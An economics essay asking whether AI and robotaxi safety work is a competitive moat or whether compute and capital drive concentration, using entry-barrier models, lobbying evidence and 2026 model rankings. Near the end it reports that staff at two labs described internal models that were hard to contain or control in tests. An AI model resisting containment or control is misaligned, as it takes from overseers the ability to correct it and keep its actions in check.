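# Does Accumulated Safety Engineering Become a Competitive Moat That Concentrates AI Development?

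## Entry barriers, and what safety engineering consists of

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a system could cause harm, making that harm less likely, and collecting evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For driverless cars and frontier AI models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), this work is expensive and slow, and the firms that started early have done far more of it than others. Some economists and policy writers suspect that this accumulated work now shields those firms from competition. Others attribute the small number of leading firms to the price of computing power and the capital needed to buy it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about definitions, because "barrier to entry" has two standard meanings, and the same cost can be a barrier under one but not the other.

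Driverless taxis show how wide the gap between an incumbent and a newcomer can be. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. To sell driverless rides in California, a newcomer must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and write a structured argument that its cars are safe, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo has driven about 2,700 times that minimum mileage. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that all the firms with Californian testing permits together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace, they would need about 30 years to match Waymo. The mileage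 rule alone probably doesn't keep newcomers out of this market.

### Moats and barriers

A competitive moat is a lasting advantage that rivals cannot cheaply copy. The investor Warren Buffett popularized the term in business. Money Guy's *A Review of Warren Buffett’s Letter to Shareholders* paraphrases him as saying that a great business has an enduring moat that protects its high returns on invested capital. Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments* includes his condition that a moat its owner must keep rebuilding ends up as no moat at all. This condition matters for safety work because firms have to redo much of it whenever the product changes.

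An entry barrier is, roughly, a cost or obstacle that a newcomer (an entrant) must overcome and that protects the firms already in the market (the incumbents). Economists disagree on a more precise definition, and McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to Joe Bain and George Stigler. Bain (1956) counted as a barrier any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. He classed large-scale production and heavy capital requirements as barriers because he found them alongside high profits. Stigler (1968) counted only costs that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. Under his definition, even a huge capital requirement is not a barrier if everyone has access to the same technology.

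Suppose proving a driverless car safe costs a billion dollars, and the incumbent spent that ten years ago while a newcomer must spend the same today. Stigler would see no entry barrier, since both firms pay. Bain would see one if having to spend that much keeps newcomers out while the incumbent charges well above its costs.

Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, works through the disagreement in a small model. Buyers want Q = 1 − P units at price P, production costs nothing, and each firm must spend an unrecoverable sum F before it can sell. A lone incumbent sets a price of 1/2, sells half a unit and takes in 1/4. If N newcomers join it, and each firm picks its output given what the others produce (Cournot competition), every firm takes in 1/(N+2)². A single newcomer would therefore take in 1/9, and will enter only if F is smaller than that.

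Now let F be the cost of proving the product safe, and set it, for illustration, at 0.12 for both firms. Nobody enters, and the incumbent keeps a profit of 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13. This is a barrier by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's. Suppose instead that the incumbent paid 0.05 and the newcomer must pay 0.10. There is now a barrier by Stigler's definition, because the newcomer pays double, yet the newcomer enters, since 0.10 is below 0.111, and the price falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Whether the incumbent once paid the same may matter for fairness, but entry depends only on the newcomer's own cost. Schmalensee concludes that Stigler's test has no useful role in judging whether entry will bring prices down.

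Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, objects that Bain never explained how the features he listed lead to high prices. If an incumbent must spend a million dollars a year to maintain its reputation and a newcomer can do the same, Carlton sees no reason to expect unusual profits. He also has doubts about Stigler's terminology, which he illustrates with an example from Stigler himself. A government issues 100 licences to operate in an industry and sells them on an open market. Every firm pays the same price for its licence, so there is no barrier by Stigler's definition, even though a 101st firm cannot enter. Carlton writes that refusing to call this a barrier seems to "mangle the English language".

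American courts have not settled on a definition. According to an FTC (2005) paper for the OECD, one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, accepts either. McAfee and Mialon propose keeping both under different names. An "economic" barrier is a cost that new entrants must incur and incumbents never did. An "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves the public worse off, even if entrants eventually arrive. Safety validation that takes years is an obvious candidate for an antitrust barrier, whether or not it is also an economic one. Bain's wider definition is more useful for explaining why so few firms lead an industry, since Stigler's covers only whether newcomers face worse terms than the incumbents did.

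### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

Variable costs, such as the electricity an AI model uses to answer queries, grow with the amount sold, while fixed costs, such as building a test suite, do not. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe large AI models as a classic case of high fixed and low variable costs. Training the model is the largest fixed cost. They cite an estimate of $630 million for Google's Gemini, released in 2023, about three quarters of it for computing. Adapting the model to each new use adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it is comparatively cheap. The average cost per customer therefore falls as the number of customers grows, which economists call economies of scale.

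A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Many fixed costs are not sunk. A taxi firm that closes can sell its cars, and a firm that rents computing power can stop renting it. Schmalensee explains that fixed costs alone do not protect incumbents, because a newcomer that could get all its money back could enter whenever prices rose, undercut the incumbent and leave again. The cost of safety work is largely sunk. Evidence that one version of the software is safe in one model of car is worth little once the firm scraps the car, though the firm might be able to sell a simulator or a library of recorded driving.

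Sunk costs discourage entry most when the outcome is uncertain, because a firm cannot recover the money once it is spent and may learn something by waiting. McAfee and Mialon argue that sunk costs and uncertainty together can delay entry even where neither would alone. California's rules create some of that uncertainty. Lawyers at Covington note on the blog Inside Global Tech that a firm must show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", that the regulations do not define the phrase, and that the department has wide discretion to decide whether an application is sufficient. A newcomer must therefore decide whether to spend a few hundred million dollars on proof without knowing how much proof the department will require.

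### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

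Vipra and Korinek give shares of 2023 spending on generative AI, though the market has changed a great deal since. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 39 percent, Microsoft 30 and Google 7. If twelve firms with 2 percent each made up the rest, the index would be 1,521 + 900 + 49 + 48 = 2,518. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so counting by model maker raises OpenAI's share to 69 percent and the index to 4,761 + 49 + 48 = 4,858. The index is nearly twice as high when the market is defined by who made the model rather than who sold the product. People arguing about AI concentration often switch between these two definitions without saying so.

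A high concentration score also doesn't show that anything is keeping rivals out. Carlton, drawing on the economist John Sutton, explains that fiercer price competition can leave an industry more concentrated because fewer firms can cover their fixed costs. Conversely, a cartel that lets anyone join will have more members and higher prices.

### What the work leaves behind

Safety engineering can protect an incumbent only to the extent that it leaves something of value once the work is done. The three parts discussed here differ a good deal in what they leave.

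Long-tail validation means showing that a system copes with the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company's engineers build such situations in a simulator, because events like a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway happen too rarely on the road to learn enough from. The simulator is "closed-loop", meaning that other cars brake and swerve in response to the tested car, whereas cars in replayed recordings ignore it. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving across millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, so the engineers can focus on the hardest cases.

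This work gives Waymo recordings of rare events, a simulator, an automated grader, detailed street maps, staff who know how such systems fail, and a record it can show to the public. Waymo has an interest in presenting all this as indispensable, but some of it is less durable than it looks. The maps need continual updating, and staff can leave for a competitor. A newcomer can also read for free Waymo's conclusion that cameras alone are not enough, which might otherwise have taken it years to reach. Later entrants may well spend less than the pioneer did, in which case there would be no entry barrier by Stigler's definition, though there might still be one by Bain's.

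A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The regulations in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* make it a legal document. The manufacturer must describe its evidence on matters ranging from cybersecurity to the safety of the AI itself, and explain how it tests for known and unknown dangers. It must also describe how it investigates incidents and, for driverless cars, how long signals take to travel between the car and the remote staff who assist it. Much of this is hard to write without having operated at least a test fleet. The manufacturer ends up with the document, the record-keeping habits behind it, and, if the department is satisfied, a permit.

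Permits are the most visible asset. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists 30 firms that could test with a safety driver, six that could test without one, and three that could deploy. The three deployment permits differed widely. Mercedes-Benz could use its system on freeways by day at up to 40 miles an hour, Nuro could run at up to 35 in two counties, and Waymo could drive at any speed and in any rain or fog across much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that safety becomes a moat once the law makes an incumbent's existing safety apparatus a condition of deployment. The Covington lawyers note that the department can revoke a permit, and that any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of operation, requires a modification with new mileage and paperwork, so incumbents also face continuing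 compliance work.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. Evaluation infrastructure is the software, test sets, computing power, staff and isolated environments needed to run such tests. For example, testing whether a model can break into computer networks requires a dummy network with no route to the internet, software that lets the model issue commands there over many attempts, and a reliable way to score the result. The software and dummy network can be reused for the next model, but the test questions eventually need replacing, because a test that every model passes no longer measures anything, and questions that leak into training data test memory instead of ability. Developers must also pay for computing power again with each new model. Of the three kinds of safety work, this one seems to give a developer the fewest advantages that a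 rival could not buy or build, apart from staff who know how to design good tests.

### Costly, unequal, decisive

The claims that safety work is costly and that the cost falls harder on entrants often appear together in this debate, but each needs its own evidence. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, gives the standard arithmetic in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*: a $2 million compliance bill is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20 percent for a startup with $10 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both firms owe the same bill, which depends on whom the rules cover and how much there is to test. A startup with rich investors also pays out of capital rather than revenue.

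The remaining claim, that safety costs explain the concentration we see, does not follow from the other two. In Schmalensee's model, the size of the safety cost alone does not determine whether removing it would let a newcomer in. Suppose the newcomer's sunk cost is 0.02 for safety plus an amount for everything else, such as chips, cars and engineers. If everything else comes to 0.10, the total of 0.12 keeps the newcomer out, and abolishing the safety cost would let it in. If everything else comes to 0.20, the safety cost is just as burdensome, but the newcomer would stay out even without it.

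## The case that safety work protects incumbents

A modest safety cost can keep out a newcomer that is already spending nearly all it can afford. People who regard safety work as a moat think this happens often and that the leading firms know it. They include the R Street Institute, critics of AI licensing, and economists who study why large companies ask for regulation. They describe five sources of protection. Safety costs are fixed, so a large firm spreads them over more sales. Firms can gather some safety evidence only by operating their products, and they can reuse tools built for one product on the next. Customers, insurers and regulators trust firms they know. Leading firms can also push for a standard they already meet. Each source depends on a condition that some kinds of safety work satisfy and others don't.

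### A fixed cost spread over more sales

The R Street Institute objects mainly to rules that prescribe infrastructure, such as a particular monitoring system or a minimum compliance staff, because these rules add fixed costs. The textbook free-entry model, which extends Schmalensee's example to any number of firms, helps show when an added fixed cost changes the number of competitors.

Suppose every firm can make a unit for c, and the market price is P = a − bQ, where Q is total output. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows that with n firms, each earns a profit of (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying its fixed cost F. Firms enter as long as this profit covers F, so the market can support n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1 firms, rounded down.

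Suppose (a − c)²/b is 100. Before paying F, each firm then earns 100/16 = 6.25 in a market of three firms, 100/25 = 4 in a market of four, and 100/36 = 2.78 in a market of five. If F is 3.5, the market has room for four firms but not five. The table adds a safety cost to F.

| Safety cost | Total fixed cost | Number of firms | Price minus unit cost, as a share of a − c | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
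| 0 | 3.50 | 4 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.55 | 4 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 4.10 | 3 | 25% | 2.15 |
| 2.75 | 6.25 | 3 | 25% | 0 |

A safety cost of 0.05 lowers the four firms' profits but doesn't change how many compete. If the cost exceeds 0.5, the fourth firm leaves the market. At any cost between 0.5 and 2.25, the three remaining firms earn more than they did with no safety cost, because they share the market with one fewer firm. At 0.60, for example, they earn over four times as much, even after paying for the safety work.

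The firms in this model decide whether to enter before they have spent anything. In a real market, four established firms would already have sunk their 3.5, and a new safety cost of 0.60 would not drive out a firm that takes in 4. But it would deter a fourth firm from joining a market of three. A cost of this size therefore protects incumbents against new entrants but does little to remove existing rivals. Its effect also shrinks as the market grows. If (a − c)²/b doubles to 200, the market supports four firms even with the safety cost of 2.75, though it would support six without it.

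A safety cost gives large firms an advantage only if it is fixed. If a firm needs one remote operator for every ten cars, or one reviewer for every million answers from its AI model, the cost grows with sales and a small firm pays about the same per sale as a large one. A high enough cost of this kind can still reduce the number of firms in a market, because it cuts the margin from which they recover their fixed costs. R Street prefers clear liability to prescribed infrastructure partly because a firm's expected payments for harm grow roughly with the harm it does, and so with its sales. But firms would still have to test their products to avoid lawsuits, and much of that testing is a fixed cost whether or not a law requires it.

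### Evidence that comes only from operating

A well-funded startup can hire engineers and lawyers within months, but a safety record takes years of operation to build. An incumbent builds that record in the course of its normal business. Each paid Waymo trip, for example, adds to the driverless mileage that the company can show to regulators. A newcomer drives its first miles at a loss, and until it has a record, cities and partners have reason not to let it operate commercially, which is how it would build one.

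AI developers learn in a similar way after release, when millions of people use a model in ways that its testers didn't foresee. Little of what they learn reaches competitors. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) notes that AI providers control the training data, the evaluation protocols and the logs of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Outsiders often can't reproduce a provider's safety claims, let alone build on them.

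How much protection this gives depends on how fast the evidence goes out of date. Suppose a firm gathers one unit of evidence a year, and a tenth of its stock becomes irrelevant each year. After ten years it holds about 6.5 units, while a rival that started three years ago and gathers evidence at the same rate holds 2.7. If half the stock becomes irrelevant each year, the older firm holds 2.0 units and the younger one 1.75, so seven extra years of work give the older firm a lead of only 0.25 units.

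Driverless cars are probably closer to the slow case, because a recording of a child running out from behind a bus stays useful through many versions of the software. For frontier AI, a good test result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, and much of what lasts is knowledge of where to look for problems. Polo argues that private know-how tends to stop protecting firms in the long run, which is why textbook models usually treat all firms as alike. But the long run could easily be a decade here, and a startup's investors may not wait that long.

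### Tools and data that serve the next product

Once a firm has a simulator or a system for running evaluations, its next product costs less to check. Suppose the safety cost of 2.75 in the table consists of 2.40 for tools and 0.35 for testing each product. Suppose also that a market has three sellers and a fourth would take in 4. A startup would need 3.50 + 2.40 + 0.35 = 6.25, so it stays out. A firm that built the tools for another product needs only 3.85, so it enters. The market still gets a fourth seller, but that seller is an established company from a neighbouring market. This tends to favour firms with many products, such as Google, over specialists, even those that have been in business longer.

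The advantage disappears if rivals can copy the tools. In the example, a startup that got them for free would also need only 3.85 and could take the fourth place itself. Safety research may be this easy to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, describes such research as having high upfront costs and substantial spillovers, meaning that other firms benefit without paying. It predicts that developers will therefore do too little of it. The worry that safety research is a moat and the worry that firms neglect it because rivals can copy it must then apply to different pieces of research. An unpublished library of failures might protect the firm that holds it, for example, but a published test method would not.

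### Trust, and the spending that wins it

Buyers who can't judge safety may rely on reputation. The R Street Institute sees this under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires users' consent for much data collection. It says people consent more readily when they know the company that is asking. Insurers, which have no loss record on which to price a newcomer's policy, could also rely on reputation, as could officials with wide discretion over how much proof is enough.

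Buyers may also pay extra for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which bear the cost when something goes wrong. The provider can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among the buyers generally leads it to invest more in safety. In that case each provider chooses how much to spend on safety, rather than law or technology setting the amount, and the leading providers have reason to spend more as the market grows.

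Economists call spending of this kind an endogenous sunk cost. Sutton developed the theory in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In the free-entry model, a larger market attracts more firms. Sutton argued that this might not happen when firms compete by spending on advertising or research, because each firm's sunk cost then rises with the size of the market.

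Polo sets out a small version of the argument, using a model that Schmalensee devised for advertising but that can also apply to visible safety. The price is given, and firm i's share of customers is Aᵢ^γ divided by the sum of that expression over all n firms, where Aᵢ is what firm i spends and γ measures how strongly customers respond. If γ is 1.5, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins 2.8 times as many customers. M is the margin per customer (price minus unit cost) times the total number of customers. When every firm spends the amount that maximizes its profit given what the others spend, each spends γM(n − 1)/n².

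With two firms and γ = 1.5, each has a margin of M/2 and spends 3M/8 on safety, leaving M/8 for its other fixed costs. With three firms, each has a margin of M/3 and spends all of it on safety, so a third firm can't cover even a small fixed cost, however large the market becomes. More generally, if γ is above 1, the number of firms can never exceed γ/(γ − 1). If γ is 1 or less, customers respond too weakly to set off this race, and a growing market attracts more firms as usual.

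Sutton's theory has held up fairly well for advertising and research. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that the data supported most of its predictions, including that market growth lowers the minimum level of concentration less where firms compete through advertising and research spending.

Concentration of this kind isn't necessarily bad for buyers. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through an example in which the number of firms rises with market size until there are about three. Beyond that point the firms begin to compete on quality, their number slowly falls and the price rises. Buyers still gain, because quality improves faster than the price rises. If the same held for safety, a market might have few sellers because customers were getting the safety they wanted.

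This argument holds only if customers can see differences in safety and respond to them strongly. Burnat and Davidson give a reason to doubt this. In their model, a customer adopts an AI system only if it meets a visible minimum, such as a certificate or a set of documents, and the vendor has no reason to open itself to more inspection than that. After adoption, switching costs make it less worthwhile for the customer to keep checking, and the vendor then does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, 37 percent when switching costs are very high, and 27 percent when they are lower, while the best outcome for society is no harm at all. Switching costs, rather than a better safety record, may therefore keep a vendor's customers for years, since a newcomer that meets the same visible minimum has a record that looks just as good.

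Sutton's theory also applies to whatever customers care about most. If they choose AI models mainly for ability, training costs escalate and safety spending lags far behind.

### A standard that the leader already meets

The sources of protection described so far arise even if no firm is trying to shut others out, but a firm can also deliberately raise its rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require a loss, works even if the rivals stay in business, and can be hard to reverse. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

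They also work out when it pays. Higher costs lead the smaller firms to produce less, and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which gives the condition

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)).

Suppose a dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, and a 1 percent price increase reduces total demand by 0.5 percent and raises rivals' supply by 2 percent. A standard that adds a dollar to rivals' cost of making one more unit would raise the price by 62 cents, so the dominant firm would gain as long as the standard raised its own average cost by less than 62 cents. If customers are more willing to go without the product, and the same price increase reduces demand by 2 percent, the limit falls to 29 cents.

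A firm can gain even from a rule that costs every firm the same. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models an industry whose firms differ in productivity. A rule that adds a fixed cost reduces everyone's profit, but it also forces out the least profitable firms, and the survivors pick up their sales. Large firms therefore lobby for such rules, much as the three survivors in the table would welcome a safety cost of 0.60. When a rule only adds to the cost of each unit, as a cigarette tax does, neither large nor small firms want it. A dominant firm can still gain from higher unit costs if its rivals' costs rise more than its own, as in Salop and Scheffman.

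In an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Macedoni and Weinberger illustrate this with the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported it, while smaller cigarette makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

To see whether this was typical, they used a machine-learning algorithm to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser rules. It classified 86 to 87 percent of the reports correctly. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th with the same capital. The gap was wider in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed. The link with size remained after they accounted for large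 firms' possible efforts to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputations.

This is good evidence that larger companies are more willing to support strict rules, but weaker evidence that the rules then keep startups out. The 2024 draft matched the lobbying reports to publicly traded companies, so even the "small" firms in the comparison were large enough to be listed on the stock market. Small firms did close more often in industries where regulation increased, but Macedoni and Weinberger caution that this doesn't prove regulation was the cause. They also found that firms with heavy debts or specialized equipment tended to oppose new rules, since adapting costs them more. A robotaxi company that would have to refit its fleet might therefore be less willing to support a new safety rule than an AI developer whose main assets are software and staff.

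Critics of AI licensing saw the same strategy in 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Congress an agency that would license large AI models and set tests for them to pass before release. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* describes the proposal as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry." Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* says it was easy for Altman to favour licensing when OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) supports binding standards and a dedicated regulator, but still calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive. R Street doesn't accuse the companies of bad faith, and thinks they can sincerely want safety while also protecting their position. The cost of a licence to newcomers doesn't depend on executives'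 motives, and is a separate question from whether such proposals amount to regulatory capture.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies are modeling it on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers. Li Jia (2026) reports in Chinese for Wallstreetcn that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to entry and leave rivals, especially open-source developers, with little say over the standards. The three companies presumably already do much of what they would write into the standard, so their own costs would hardly rise.

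But to profit as Salop and Scheffman describe, the labs would also need their rivals' costs to rise. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial edge. That competition gives the labs a motive to want a demanding standard, but it also limits what they could gain from one, because customers who can switch to a model the standard doesn't cover won't pay more for one it does. In Salop and Scheffman's limiting case, customers leave at the slightest price increase, and the dominant firm gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs. The labs would be closer to having a moat if governments,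 insurers or large customers refused to use any model without the body's approval.

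## The case that compute and capital, not safety work, concentrate AI

Even without safety requirements, a newcomer hoping to compete with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would still have to buy chips, hire scarce engineers, gather data and win customers. People who doubt that safety work is a moat think these costs explain most of the concentration in AI. They also argue that rivals can copy much of the safety work for free, and that the firms that do most of it may lose sales by delaying or withholding their models.

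### What a frontier model takes

In the 2023 version of their paper, Vipra and Korinek predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. They expected competition among less capable models to be "quite intense". Besides economies of scale, a developer has economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code. Suppose training costs 100 and adapting a model to each use costs 2. A developer that serves ten uses with one model spends 120, while ten specialists that each train their own spend 1,020 in total. Specialists can often use smaller models, so the real gap is narrower.

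Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of that paper, describe what a developer has to buy. Over the 15 years to 2024, leading developers increased the computation used in training about fourfold a year and their spending on it about threefold a year. Nvidia supplied chips to all of them and, by one estimate, held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Engineers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer must pay a premium to hire them. Data has also become harder to get, since 79 percent of American news sites now block OpenAI's data-collecting software. A newcomer may have to pay for text that the first developers collected free, which would be a barrier to entry even by Stigler's strict definition. Google and Microsoft can also put their models into office software that customers already use.

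Estimates of these costs are rough. The 2024 revision puts the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million, while the figures in the earlier version imply about $470 million.

Whether rising costs drive out competitors depends on how fast the market grows. In the free-entry model, suppose that each year the size of the market, (a − c)²/b, doubles and the fixed cost F grows by a factor of 3.09, the historical rate for spending on training compute.

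| Year | Market size | Fixed cost | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 10.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 33.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 800 | 103.3 | 1 |

The number of firms falls from four to one in three years even with no safety cost. Adding 10 percent to the fixed cost for safety work would leave every number in the last column unchanged. Adding 20 percent would leave one fewer firm in years 0 and 1 and make no difference after that. If the market also grew by a factor of 3.09, it would keep its four firms. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster.

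So far no developer has monopolized the frontier. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

The firms that joined or left the race in that period seem to have done so mainly because of money. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that had raised $1.3 billion, and paid it $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment needs played an important role in all three takeovers,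 and they don't mention safety costs as a cause.

### Who is near the frontier in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. The table compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight ones. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the October scores come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The firm revised the index between April and October, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

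| Date (2026) | Leading closed models | Leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) 60; Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) 57; Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) 57 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) 54; MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) 54; DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5 58; Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 53 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 |

All the open-weight models in the table are Chinese. The startup Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, and published the model's weights on 4 November. The closed developers, who were three points ahead in October, have since released stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the index in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed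 models. It scores Kimi at 46 to 47 instead of 55, so its gap may not be comparable with October's.

Scores on the research group Epoch AI's own index suggest a lag of at least half a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored 150, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155 six months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter.

Other developers have entered too. Amazon's Ergo matched the benchmark level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after 177 days, according to EconoTimes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Meta's new Muse Wonder scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The French startup Mistral ranked third on a general-knowledge test in a comparison by Vipra and Korinek in early 2024, scoring 81 to GPT-4's 90, and Artificial Analysis still tracks it. Thinking Machines, an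 American startup, released a small open-weight model in November 2026 that scored 20.

This looks much like the two-tier market that Vipra and Korinek described in 2024, with a few well-funded developers at the top and strong competition below, though the lower tier has at times come closer to the top than they expected. Many of the followers are also rich. Amazon, Meta and Xiaomi are large companies, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Limited access to chips still seems to constrain the Chinese developers. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could push the next model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

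### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

If followers can copy safety work, the pioneer may end up worse off than they are. In Schmalensee's market, a lone seller earns 0.25 and each of two sellers earns 0.111. Suppose that entering costs 0.12, with 0.08 for chips and staff and 0.04 for safety work. A newcomer that must pay all of it stays out. If it can copy half of the safety work for free, it pays only 0.10 and enters. The pioneer then earns 0.111 after spending 0.12 and loses money, while the follower makes a small profit. A firm that foresaw this might skip the safety work or never enter.

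Knowledge can leak in at least three ways. Developers publish some of it, as Anthropic did in the 186-page report on risks and safeguards it issued in August 2026. Staff take some with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Korinek and Vipra note that new entrants often have to hire people who already work for the market leaders. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate the output of a leader's stronger model.

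Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of using AI to reach a given level of capability falls roughly fivefold to tenfold a year, which suggests that a lead loses value quickly. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Distillation is one reason, along with better software and cheaper chips. These figures cover running models, not training them, so they are better evidence of how long a leader can charge a premium than of how much a follower must invest.

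A Google engineer made the broadest version of this argument in a memo that leaked in May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers protecting it from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed with the memo about the most advanced models. They have since pointed out that developers shared less research on model design after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which makes catching up harder. Developers may be more willing to publish safety methods than model designs because they want regulators and customers to see that they take safety seriously.

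Evidence of safety is harder to copy than safety methods, because a follower that adopts a leader's test still has to run it on its own model and fix whatever it finds. Distillation might pass on some of the leader's good behaviour, but Epoch notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A follower could therefore look closer to the leader in ability and safety than it is.

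### Delay and withheld models

Safety work can also put the firm that does it at a disadvantage. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

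OpenAI replied to the concern that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The article's sources were anonymous and described their colleagues' opinions, so it is better evidence of alarm inside the companies than of how dangerous the models are. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety, in which case the companies might not hold back for long.

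OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month it announced a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such delays are expensive when a rival's release can take the top spot within weeks, and these came as OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing very large share offerings.

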